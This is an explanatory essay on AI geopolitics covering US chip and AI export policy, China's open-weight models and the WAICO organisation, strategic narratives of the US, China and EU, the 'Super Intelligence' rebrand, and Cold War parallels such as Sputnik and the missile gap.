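The research firm Dell'Oro estimated that Huawei had nearly 30% of world telecoms-equipment sales in 2019, well ahead of Nokia and Ericsson. No American company made a complete 5G radio network, so the United States could not offer a better product of its own. Instead, it tried to change how buyers chose a supplier. American officials argued that governments should first ask whether Beijing could compel the supplier to spy or to shut the network down, and only then consider price and performance.

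Australia needed little persuading and excluded Huawei in August 2018. Britain was less convinced, and in January 2020 it decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the outer parts of its 5G networks. In May the United States barred chipmakers that used American tools from producing Huawei's designs without a licence. In July Britain reversed its decision and told operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. British officials explained that they could no longer vouch for products that would have to use unfamiliar chips. The United States had influenced Britain less through two years of argument than through this one rule, which drew on American structural power over chipmaking.

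By 2026 the campaign had divided the market, because Washington had led its allies to weigh security as well as price when choosing suppliers, while buyers elsewhere still compared prices. The United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and Sweden keep Huawei out of their 5G networks or are removing it, and Germany gave its operators until the end of 2026 to take it out of the core. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed making the removal of high-risk suppliers compulsory across the EU. But Huawei still had around 30% of world sales in 2024, by Dell'Oro's estimate, because it kept its customers in China and many in the rest of Asia, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America.

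The common standard survived all this. A Huawei phone works on an Ericsson network, and operators could replace one supplier with another, though this was expensive. Congress had to provide nearly $5 billion to help small American carriers do it.

### Selling the whole stack

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was subtitled "Winning the Race". Its hostility to regulation and to "woke AI" got most of the headlines, according to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) by GPPi, a Berlin think tank. The plan also included a less noticed programme to export the American technology stack, meaning all the layers needed to run AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications. By a strict count in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), most of the plan's 103 recommendations had made some progress by late August 2026.

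The export programme openly relies on lock-in. *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting the programme, argues that a country that builds its hospitals or power grid on American AI adopts American privacy and security standards by default, and that the choice "becomes nearly impossible to reverse once the infrastructure is in place". The programme also bars Chinese companies and technologies from taking part, as the law firm Simpson Thacher points out in *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026).

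The programme has moved slowly. The Commerce Department invited proposals in April 2026 and had 78 applications by July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The department named the first 33 consortia, or groups of companies, on 16 November, nearly sixteen months after Trump ordered the programme, and no sales have followed yet. According to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026), American diplomats offer the consortia's packages to foreign governments from a "menu", and a package that a buyer chooses gets faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing.

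The larger commitments have come through separate deals between governments. In November 2025 Washington authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. A year later it agreed to authorise up to 300,000 for Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). American companies will operate the data centres that receive up to 200,000 of them. Qatar must also accept rules on physical access, remote access and customers, with American officials monitoring compliance. These terms show how exporting a stack can bind the buyer, though deliveries may fall well short of the authorised limits.

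It is also hard to tell what the government adds. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* against using the program to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) had advised concentrating on "swing markets", strategically important countries where private companies may invest too little. The rich Gulf states hardly fit that description. Another think tank, the Institute for Progress (IFP), wanted benchmarks for success from the start and objected to making American companies form consortia. The program's second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, relaxes the rules a little by letting companies propose single deals without covering every layer.

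The US government itself did the most damage to the sales pitch. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that export controls now covered its two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, everywhere outside the United States and for foreigners inside it. Anthropic then cut off every customer, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government had not published the order. The interruption was temporary, but a foreign ministry that had built a service on either model would have lost that service overnight, with no way to appeal.

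### Giving the weights away

No government can do that with a model whose weights a customer has already downloaded. This is a large part of the appeal of China's open-weight models, and it is also why they exert influence differently. Users come to depend on them through habit, as programmers learn a model's quirks and build tools around it. The models can also steer users towards particular hardware. When DeepSeek released its V3.1 model in August 2025, it said it had chosen one of the model's number formats to suit the next generation of Chinese chips.

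The US government's AI Action Plan also encourages American open models, on the grounds that they could become global standards in parts of business and research.

The influence a state gains from popular open models is weak, however. Meta's Llama was the usual starting point for open development in 2023 and 2024, but Alibaba's Qwen displaced it within about a year, and another model could displace Qwen just as fast. The publisher also does not control what people do with a model. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions Beijing censors. This is evidence against the idea that Chinese models will spread Chinese political rules around the world, although most users never retrain a model.

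### A new organisation in Shanghai

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference on 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan. The non-binding plan calls for help with computing infrastructure in poorer countries, open-source cooperation, energy-saving AI and common standards through existing international bodies, with the United Nations at the centre. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and on 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. Xi Jinping presented WAICO the next day as an answer to "the call of the Global South", in the words of Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

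*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European standards project in China, lists WAICO's members as of August. Eight countries, including Iran and Vietnam, had joined after the ceremony, bringing the total to 37: 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). The members include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, Britain, Japan, India, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and all EU members have not joined. SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the members have nearly half the world's people, but their populations add up to closer to two-fifths. China accounts for more than 40% of the members' combined population.

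The law professor Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) went through the agreement article by article and found that it sets up two organs, a decision-making Council of member states and a Secretariat. The organisation is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, train people, coordinate strategies and technical standards, and encourage open-source work. None of these functions involves inspecting a laboratory, licensing a model or punishing a member. The agreement also limits WAICO to civilian AI, which keeps military uses off its agenda. This is the kind of exclusion that Bachrach and Baratz had in mind, though it probably suited most of the signatories as well as China.

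The Council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members must attend to form a quorum. If 38 states take part, 26 make a quorum, and 18 of those 26 can pass a decision. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes would be enough with the original 29 states, but two-thirds of a quorum of 20 rounds up to 14. He worries more that WAICO could begin work with very few members. The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, and any two of three members would form a quorum.

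By 9 November China had become the first country to ratify the agreement on the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The Xinhua report *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman who said the organization had 38 founding members and promised practical projects for developing countries.

Magliveras thinks WAICO could matter even without enforcement powers. The UN has produced resolutions on AI, a scientific panel and a dialogue that first met in July 2026, but its members are not negotiating a treaty. If WAICO drafts detailed principles before any UN treaty talks begin, negotiators may start from its text. This seems the most plausible way for a weak body to set an agenda. But WAICO's members would first have to agree on something specific, which may be hard for a group that includes Brazil, Iran and Serbia.

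WAICO places few obligations on its members compared with the American programme. A member can withdraw on a year's notice and may keep buying American technology. Qatar has accepted continuing American supervision because it gets chips that China cannot match. The United States also has its own grouping, Pax Silica, for the materials and factories behind AI. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reported that the State Department started a programme in August 2026 to speed up trade within the group.

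### What other countries get out of it

Countries courted by both sides can ask for something in return for choosing one. G42, the UAE's main AI company, sold its stakes in Chinese companies and agreed to remove Chinese equipment, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The numerical example suggests why timing matters. The first country to choose A can ask for more than 2, and the third for almost nothing. By the fourth, A's sponsor no longer needs to offer anything, unless B's sponsor is bidding too.

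Minor sources of leverage can disappear quickly. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would run on Huawei's chips, and a day later the ministry withdrew the statement. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil, Singapore and Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the rule by citing a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. The rule could also look like punishment for joining WAICO, as three of the five countries have done, but Singapore and Thailand have not joined. Subsidiaries of American companies are exempt if they report what they do, so these countries can still host American data centres more easily than they can equip their own firms.

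Some governments want to depend less on either supplier. After the order against Anthropic, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said, "It is never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The EU had launched a "tech sovereignty" initiative earlier that month. India joined Pax Silica in February 2026 and has stayed out of WAICO, but an article on Just Security describes it as hedging against heavy reliance on American technology because Washington no longer applies its export rules predictably.

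The cheapest hedge for a country today is to run Chinese open-weight models on American chips. This protects the country if an American company withdraws its model, and it costs far less than training one at home. The country is still vulnerable on chips, because a government that wants new ones in quantity needs US approval or has to wait until Huawei can make enough for customers outside China.

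## What an AI narrative is, and what the United States, China and the EU each tell

A government that buys American chips or downloads a Chinese model is also guessing which country it will need more in ten years. Washington and Beijing each tell a story that could inform that guess. The American story is that the United States has to stay ahead of an authoritarian rival. The Chinese story is that a country that started behind is catching up and helping others do the same. The European Union's story is that people will come to prefer AI they can trust.

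### Stories with a purpose

A strategic narrative is a story with actors, a plot and an expected ending that a political actor tells to shape how others behave. Political scientists often take this definition from *Strategic Narratives* (2013), by Alister Miskimmon, Ben O'Loughlin and Laura Roselle. In the race narrative, for example, the United States and China are racing to a decisive AI capability, and the winner will dominate the loser.

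Miskimmon and colleagues sort narratives by subject. A system narrative is about who runs the world and how that is changing, such as two superpowers replacing one. An identity narrative is about who a country is, as when Chinese leaders speak of "national rejuvenation", meaning recovery from a century of humiliation by foreign powers. An issue narrative explains why a problem needs a particular policy, such as chip controls. People tend to judge an issue narrative by the system and identity narratives they already believe. Chip controls will seem prudent to someone who sees two superpowers fighting for the top place, but insulting to someone who sees foreigners holding China back yet again.

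Miskimmon and colleagues also follow a narrative from formation, when officials argue over drafts, through projection in speeches, plans and the press, to reception by an audience. The audience may believe the story, ignore it or retell it with a different villain, as Americans did when they quoted only half of Putin's 2017 remark about ruling the world. Researchers know most about projection, because governments publish their strategy papers. Formation happens mostly in private, and measuring reception takes surveys or interviews.

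*Narratives of "Tech Wars"* (Lambach, Landwehr-Matlé and Oppermann, 2023) describes two traditions of research on such narratives. Some scholars treat a narrative as a tool that governments use to win support and send signals. Others study how telling a narrative affects the people who tell it. For example, an official who has spent ten years warning about a race may find it hard to judge any policy except by its effect on speed. A sentence in a strategy paper can therefore be either a calculated message or something its writers sincerely believe.

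### Frames, imaginaries and other relatives

A frame is a choice of words or emphasis that highlights one aspect of an issue. Unlike a narrative, it needs no plot. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has begun to call data centres "superintelligence factories", as Lawler (2026) reports in *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*. The phrase draws attention to what the buildings produce and away from the electricity they use, but it doesn't tell a story. "AI race" is also a frame when a headline writer uses it in passing. It becomes a narrative once somebody explains who is competing, what the winner gains and what happens to the loser.

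A "sociotechnical imaginary" is a publicly shared vision of a desirable future that a society expects science and technology to bring about. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term in 2009 to compare nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. Americans expected their government to keep a dangerous technology contained, while South Koreans expected theirs to use it to build up the nation. China's "smart society", in which AI helps to run hospitals, schools and city traffic, is an example from AI, provided that ordinary Chinese people share the vision and not only the officials who write about it. An imaginary develops over years, through budgets and school lessons, and no single author controls it, whereas a speechwriter can produce a new narrative in a week.

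Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security* (1998) and argued that securitisation succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim. In December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" and called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Congress has done neither, so this is an attempt at securitisation. The chip controls of October 2022 went further, because the US government restricted trade in commercial goods on security grounds and most of Congress approved.

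A forecast is a claim about what will happen, preferably with a date and a probability so that people can check it later. For example, Moonshot's warning that its major releases could come more than a year apart is a forecast, and its accuracy doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of Moonshot. But a person who tells a strategic narrative may hope to be wrong. Someone who warns Congress that China will win the race usually wants Congress to prevent it.

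Propaganda is harder to separate from narrative, because it is a method of persuasion that often involves a story. A strategic narrative can be honest and even accurate, whereas a propagandist systematically selects facts, exaggerates or lies for a cause. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, for example, credited the founding of WAICO to "mankind" in a headline, although the United States, India and every EU country had stayed out.

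### What researchers found in the documents

Writers in English were describing AI as a competition well before China published its 2017 plan. Across more than 4,000 articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, the American site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs, the share of AI articles that mentioned a contest, such as an arms race, a "Sputnik moment" or a battle for talent, peaked in 2015. The number of such articles kept growing, but the number about other aspects of AI grew faster.

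Most of these writers used the idea of a competition to explain events, but a growing share used it to demand a change of policy or criticised the idea itself. Among those demanding change, the Americans came most often from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department, and the non-Americans came most often from the French and Russian governments. The 2015 peak may partly reflect how few articles about AI there were at the time. Three English-language outlets are also weak evidence of what people in China were reading.

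"Talking AI into Being" (2022), by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, examines the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. They found that all four follow almost the same pattern. The government presents AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, recalls the nation's great achievements, points to foreign competitors and then offers to lead the country through the upheaval. The futures the strategies describe differ much more. Germany, for instance, promoted "AI made in Germany" as a mark of quality, while France called its programme "AI for Humanity". Bareis and Katzenbach argue that governments help bring these futures about by funding them.

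The similar structure of these narratives is weaker evidence of shared beliefs than it looks. Any ministry seeking funding has reason to argue that its field is important and that other countries are ahead. Lambach and colleagues also point out that governments watch one another when they write AI policy, so some of the similarity probably comes from copying.

*Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026), by the same group of political scientists, is the largest comparison of the three powers. It covers 81 official American, Chinese and EU strategies, white papers and policy reports from 2016 to mid-2023.

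The researchers divided each story into a setting, protagonists and a plot, a method the 2023 paper describes in detail. For the setting, they noted whether a document described the world as confrontational, competitive or cooperative, presented AI as an opportunity or a danger, and stressed the economy or security. For the protagonists, they recorded the motives and actions that each power attributed to the others. The plot was what a power wanted from AI and what it planned to do at home and abroad to get it. All three researchers first read the same three documents, one from each power, compared their results and revised the categories. They repeated this with three more documents before coding the rest.

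### The three stories side by side

The table shows the stories that Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues reconstructed. The endings are partly inferred from the goals, because few strategy papers describe the world after the goal is reached.

| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own part | The leader, under challenge | A challenger on the way to the top | One leader among several |
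| The other actors | China is the main rival and Europe a like-minded partner with too many rules | The United States is the leader to catch, the EU a regulator and possible market | The United States is both partner and competitor, China a systemic rival |
| What AI is for | Military superiority and world leadership | Development, modernisation and national "rejuvenation" | Competitiveness, along with rights, democracy and trust |
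| Plot | Win the race, or at least don't lose it | Catch up, overtake and avoid isolation | Compete by being trustworthy |
| Ending | The United States keeps its place | China is an AI superpower by 2030 and others recognise it as one | Other countries follow European norms |

The American story is about keeping a lead, so almost any Chinese progress counts as a loss. A Chinese official can report the same progress as another step in the plan. Lambach and colleagues found these steps in the Chinese documents: parity with other countries by 2018, a competitive advantage by 2020, some world-leading technologies by 2025, and status as the world's main AI innovation centre by 2030. The State Council admitted in 2017 that China was still behind the developed countries, which fits a story about catching up but would be much more awkward in one about defending a lead.

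China's narrative also includes cooperation, but usually with China in a leading role. Officials called for open-source communities and joint work on standards and military ethics, and they wanted Chinese experts to edit international standards and Chinese companies to lead in writing them. In 2021 the Foreign Ministry opposed "exclusive groups" and argued that countries should not seek absolute military advantage. WAICO came after the period of the study, but it fits this narrative well because it is open to many countries and held its founding ceremony in Shanghai.

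Unlike both superpowers, the EU does not seek to be the sole leader. Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues describe it as more of a bystander to the American-Chinese rivalry, though it wants to lead on norms and standards.

The three powers' stories describe several rivalries rather than a single race. Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues found the greatest risk of confrontation over chips, data and computing infrastructure. Competition for talent was among the most important rivalries for all three powers but carried less risk of confrontation. In research, each power depends on the others. Norms and standards involved both rivalry and cooperation. A negotiator could therefore reasonably hope for agreement on a testing standard, but have almost no hope of agreement on chips.

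The researchers also suggest that the three powers may be seeking status, meaning recognition by others as a leading AI power, apart from any gain in wealth or security. They compare AI with earlier technologies that brought prestige, and the 2023 paper cites research on the "space club", the informal group of spacefaring countries that make the rules for outer space. The suggestion is plausible because all three powers treat leadership as valuable in itself. But a government seeking wealth or security might use the same language, so Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues are right to call status only a possible driver.

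Spending would be a better test of whether a government wants status or growth. A government that wants status should favour visible feats with little practical use, while one that wants growth should fund the adoption of AI in ordinary factories. China's "AI Plus" adoption targets look more like the pursuit of growth, although a 90% target also has publicity value.

In 2023 Lambach and colleagues concluded that the three powers had not fully securitised AI, that "arms race" was a misnomer, and that official language was becoming more down-to-earth. In 2026 they found that the documents reinforced expectations of an intensifying "AI race" between the United States and China. These conclusions are compatible, because an arms race is a military build-up and most of the competition over AI is not military. But the 2023 paper reported results only for China, and the documents in both studies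 end at about the same date. The gloomier conclusion in 2026 therefore probably reflects the American documents, or later events, more than any change in the Chinese documents.

### How the stories have changed since 2023

The American story has become more ambitious. An order in January 2025 made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Dominance implies that other countries submit, whereas leadership can leave room for them to succeed. In the AI Action Plan that July, Trump wrote that breakthroughs in technologies such as AI could "reshape the global balance of power" (quoted in GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*). David Sacks told reporters that the world was competing to lead in AI and that the administration wanted the United States to win, according to CIO Dive.

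American policy is more cautious than this story and Trump's speeches suggest. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), includes a section on secure deployment of frontier models that assigns work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency.

The EU has moved towards the language of the superpowers. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe was not too late because the AI race was "far from over". She announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. That November, the Commission proposed delaying some of the main obligations in the EU's own AI Act. The European narrative still includes trust, but the Commission now treats rules partly as a burden on European companies, which weakens the claim that good rules are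 Europe's competitive advantage.

### What official papers cannot show about motives

The finding that China's AI narrative is more economic than America's may reflect a real difference between the two countries, or only a difference in what their governments publish. The 15 Chinese documents in the 2023 paper came mainly from the State Council, civilian ministries, internet regulators and standards bodies, which are likely to write more about industry than about weapons. The Pentagon publishes unclassified AI strategies, while the Chinese military publishes far less.

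The Chinese papers hardly ever name the United States or the EU, either. Lambach and colleagues had to infer from context whom the writers meant by phrases such as "major developed countries". They were open about this, and their readings are sensible, but their account of the American role in China's narrative is partly inference.

Translation adds another difficulty. In English, China appears to want to become a manufacturing, cyber, network and education superpower. The Chinese word translated as "superpower" is normally *qiangguo*, literally "strong country", which sounds less like a bid for global dominance. "Cyber superpower" and "network superpower" are common translations of the same Chinese phrase, so an English reader may mistake one ambition for two.

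A government's actions are better evidence of what it wants than its narrative is, especially when the narrative conflicts with its other interests. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China while American officials were calling for victory in the AI race, and Beijing held up the purchases. Neither government acted as if getting ahead quickly mattered more than everything else. Actions are imperfect evidence too, because a government can act against its own aims through bad planning or disagreement among its agencies.

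### "Super Intelligence" as a test case

In September 2026 the US government renamed AI "super intelligence". *Trump orders AI rebrand as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reports that Trump had already posted several polls asking his followers for a better name, and that "superior intelligence" won at least one of them. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". He said American documents would use the new name, and he hoped the rest of the world's would too.

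He signed the order a week later, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The menu of the web page carrying the fact sheet still listed "Lead the World in AI" among the president's priorities. The order's stated reason is that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when they first spoke of artificial intelligence. But the order makes the term less accurate, because it defines Super Intelligence by the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by humans, including a spam filter.

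Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the term "artificial intelligence" for now, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a proposed new legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026).

Lawler instead attributes the change to fear among leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley that public anger about AI and data centres would slow the technology down. The timing supports this, because Trump took up the idea amid protests over data centres, worries about jobs and warnings from AI researchers. He could have had both motives, disliking the word and also seeing a political use in replacing it.

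Xi Jinping visited Washington between the UN speech and the order. Al Jazeera's *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026) reports that Trump wrote afterwards that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

Beijing did not confirm this. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China attached importance to the American position and "respects their choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The spokesperson also proposed further talks to seek consensus, which suggests that the two presidents had not already reached one. Xinhua used "artificial intelligence" throughout the report, and WAICO's full name still contains those words. Beijing most likely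 was politely declining to argue about the American term.

Trump's complaint also applies less in Chinese. The word for "artificial" in "artificial intelligence" is *rengong*, which means roughly "man-made" and does not suggest a fake as readily as the English word can.

In a YouGov poll of Americans that Lawler cites, 53% preferred the term "artificial intelligence", 9% preferred "super intelligence" and 38% chose neither. YouGov conducted the poll in the week of the order, when the old name had been in use for decades, so a large majority for it was likely. The poll also doesn't show whether the new name changes what people think of the technology. To find out, a pollster could ask two random halves of a sample the same question about data centres or safety rules, using a different name for each half.

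Officials have mostly complied, with lapses. Giella found that the State Department's page on Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, introduces it as an effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep the old term. People can also repeat an official term without believing anything new. Some AI companies told Lawler they would use "SI" when meeting the president or working with the federal government, and others did not expect it to spread further. One person compared the new term with the Gulf of America, Trump's name for the Gulf of Mexico.

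The name "SI" is a frame that emphasizes the technology's power and plays down the idea that it is an imitation. The name alone is not a narrative, because it has no actors or plot. Replacing every "AI" with "SI" in the January 2025 order on dominance would not change the order's story. The White House also treats the name as a brand, which an owner promotes and polices to make people feel better about a product. Trump has even called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy.

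The narrative is in the text around the name. The order describes American innovators surpassing everything their predecessors imagined and opening a new era. In the UN speech, Trump used the new name while describing a race against China that the United States had to win and promising to encourage the technology and "not rein it in". The name may come to remind listeners of that story, but only if they already know it.

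The name has a weakness as a brand because "superintelligence" was already the usual word for the kind of system that many researchers fear most. Trump adopted it in the same speech in which he dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax. Giella reports that in early December Trump was still defending the term as more accurate, but added that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be "a little bit careful".

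The overlap also causes practical trouble. Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve "super intelligence" for frontier models that have reached or nearly reached that level, while executive agencies use it for all AI. At the September summit, the two governments set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. An American negotiator who wants to discuss only systems more capable than any human now has to explain which kind they mean.

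## What a state can gain or lose by shaping expectations about technology

Renaming AI cost the White House almost nothing, but other official stories about technology have led governments and companies to spend billions of dollars. Some of the most effective stories were false or badly exaggerated. A government that shapes expectations about a technology may hope to attract more money and talent at home, coordinate private investment, influence a rival's decisions, or gain status. It can achieve each of these only under certain conditions, and the best-documented tests come from the Cold War.

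### What has to be true for a story to pay off

The most familiar reason for a state to shape expectations about technology is to mobilise money and talent at home. Research ministries compete for funds with hospitals, roads and tax cuts, and a story about a foreign threat or a grand goal can help them get more. This works if the audience controls the money and thinks that spending it will help. The country also needs scientists who can use the money. A legislature can double a research budget in a year, but training an engineer takes several. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that a good part of past increases in American federal research spending had gone into higher pay for existing scientists and engineers.

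A government can also coordinate investors by supplying an account of a new technology's future. Nobody can calculate what a new technology will earn in fifteen years, so investors behave as if some plausible account of it were true. The sociologist Jens Beckert, in *Imagined Futures* (2016), calls such accounts "fictional expectations" because investors go along with them much as readers go along with a novel, not because they are false.

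Suppose a chipmaker, a power company and many other firms are each deciding whether to invest in a new kind of computing. A firm earns 3 if enough others invest, loses 1 if they do not, and gets 0 by staying out. If p is the chance it gives to enough others investing, it expects to earn

3p − 1 × (1 − p) = 4p − 1

and so it invests when p is above 25%. At 20% it expects to lose 0.2 and stays out. At 30% it expects to gain 0.2 and invests. A government story that moves every firm's belief from 20% to 30% therefore brings the investment about, and each firm then earns the full 3. The forecast comes true because the firms believed it.

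The same ten-point rise in belief would achieve nothing if it were from 5% to 15%. Firms also need to know that the others have heard the story, so a published plan works better than a private briefing. The technology must also be likely enough to work. Suppose it has only a 20% chance of working even if everyone invests, and each firm gains 3 if it works and loses 1 if it fails. A firm that is certain the others will invest then expects 3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.8, a loss of 0.2. The government could still get firms to invest by also exaggerating the technology's prospects, but the firms would probably lose their money.

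Influencing a rival government is harder because it has good reason to be suspicious. Political scientists distinguish cheap talk, which is as easy to produce when false as when true, from costly signals, which would be impossible or too expensive for a state without the capability. Putting a satellite in orbit is a costly signal that a country has a large rocket, but its leader's claim to have a hundred more is cheap talk. If that claim is a bluff, it works only while the rival cannot check it, and only if the rival responds as the bluffer wants. A frightened rival may give way, but it may also build a larger force of its own or find a cheap countermeasure. Outsiders can test an AI model within hours of its release, so states have little room to bluff about public models, but claims about unreleased ones are much harder to check.

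A state gains status from a technology if foreigners can see the achievement and regard it as a mark of a leading power, and if no rival soon outdoes it. The political scientists Paul Musgrave and Daniel Nexon have explained the American Moon landings partly as an investment in prestige that helped the United States keep its position among its allies. A better fertiliser may do a country more good but would earn it less status, because few people abroad would notice it.

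### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets had overtaken them in science and would soon be able to hit them with nuclear missiles. They were partly right, because Soviet engineers had made the first successful flight of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik. But the rocket made a poor weapon, according to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of studies published with declassified CIA documents. It needed so much ground equipment that the Soviet Union deployed it at only one operational location. Sputnik accurately demonstrated Soviet engineering ability, but Americans also inferred from it a missile force that did not exist.

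Soviet leaders seem not to have expected the prestige that Sputnik brought them. The newspaper Pravda reported the launch modestly the next day and gave it the whole front page only after the editors had seen the reaction abroad.

The United States responded to Sputnik quickly and broadly. In 1958 Congress created NASA, and the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) to fund military and industrial research. According to Bird and Bird, the government also started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Congress also passed the National Defense Education Act, which authorised roughly a billion dollars for student loans, fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. Broad bills for federal aid to education had failed for years before Stewart McClure, a Senate aide, advised his committee's chairman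 to present one as a defence measure. McClure later said the act's title had been his idea.

The race to the Moon came later and cost far more. In 1973 NASA put the cost of the Apollo programme at $25.4 billion. In April 1961, eight days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in orbit, President Kennedy had asked his vice-president to find a space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". The Moon suited him because neither country yet had a rocket large enough to take people there, so the Soviet lead counted for less. Kennedy used a superpower's ability to set the agenda to replace a contest he was losing with one he thought he could win, and the world accepted that the first country to land people on the Moon would win the space race.

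ARPA is the best evidence that a scare can lead a state to fund useful work. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) describes it as the main funder of American AI research from the late 1950s until the 1980s, and it also funded the network that grew into the internet. Neither had much to do with Soviet rockets. The United States might have funded some of this research without Sputnik, since it was already spending heavily on military computing. Sputnik's effect is clearer for the education law, whose supporters had wanted something like it for years but lacked the votes.

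### The missile gap

After Sputnik, many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, far more ICBMs than the United States. In the mid-1950s, American intelligence agencies had predicted a Soviet fleet of about 500 long-range bombers. CIA economists then studied the tail numbers on the aircraft and worked out that the factory was building them in batches of five, half the number the Air Force assumed. In November 1957, the agencies made the forecast behind the missile gap, predicting 500 Soviet ICBMs by the end of 1962. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, argues that Air Force Intelligence had essentially replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number.

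The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged Americans to overestimate his country's missile force. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and by June CIA officials were treating the claim as fact. His son Sergei, a missile engineer, later recalled asking him why he boasted of turning out rockets like sausages when the country had only a few. Khrushchev replied that the important thing was for the Americans to believe it.

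The table compares the forecasts that American agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of Soviet launchers that later analysis established. It comes from a once-secret history by CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which is also in the volume by Bird and Bird.

| Date | Actual ICBM launchers | Air Force forecast | Forecast by most agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
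| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The main forecast of the Soviet missile force for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The military services' estimates also matched their budget interests. A large Soviet force justified a large American one, which the Air Force would run, and the Air Force gave the highest estimates. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest and most accurate ones. The CIA discounted the Army and Navy estimates partly because it could see the motive.

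CIA analysts had had doubts for some time. A panel of outside experts had expected the Soviet Union to fly 30 to 40 ICBM tests by the summer of 1959, but the panel counted only 25. The low count did not prove that the Soviets had few missiles, and U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country. In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that Khrushchev was bluffing.

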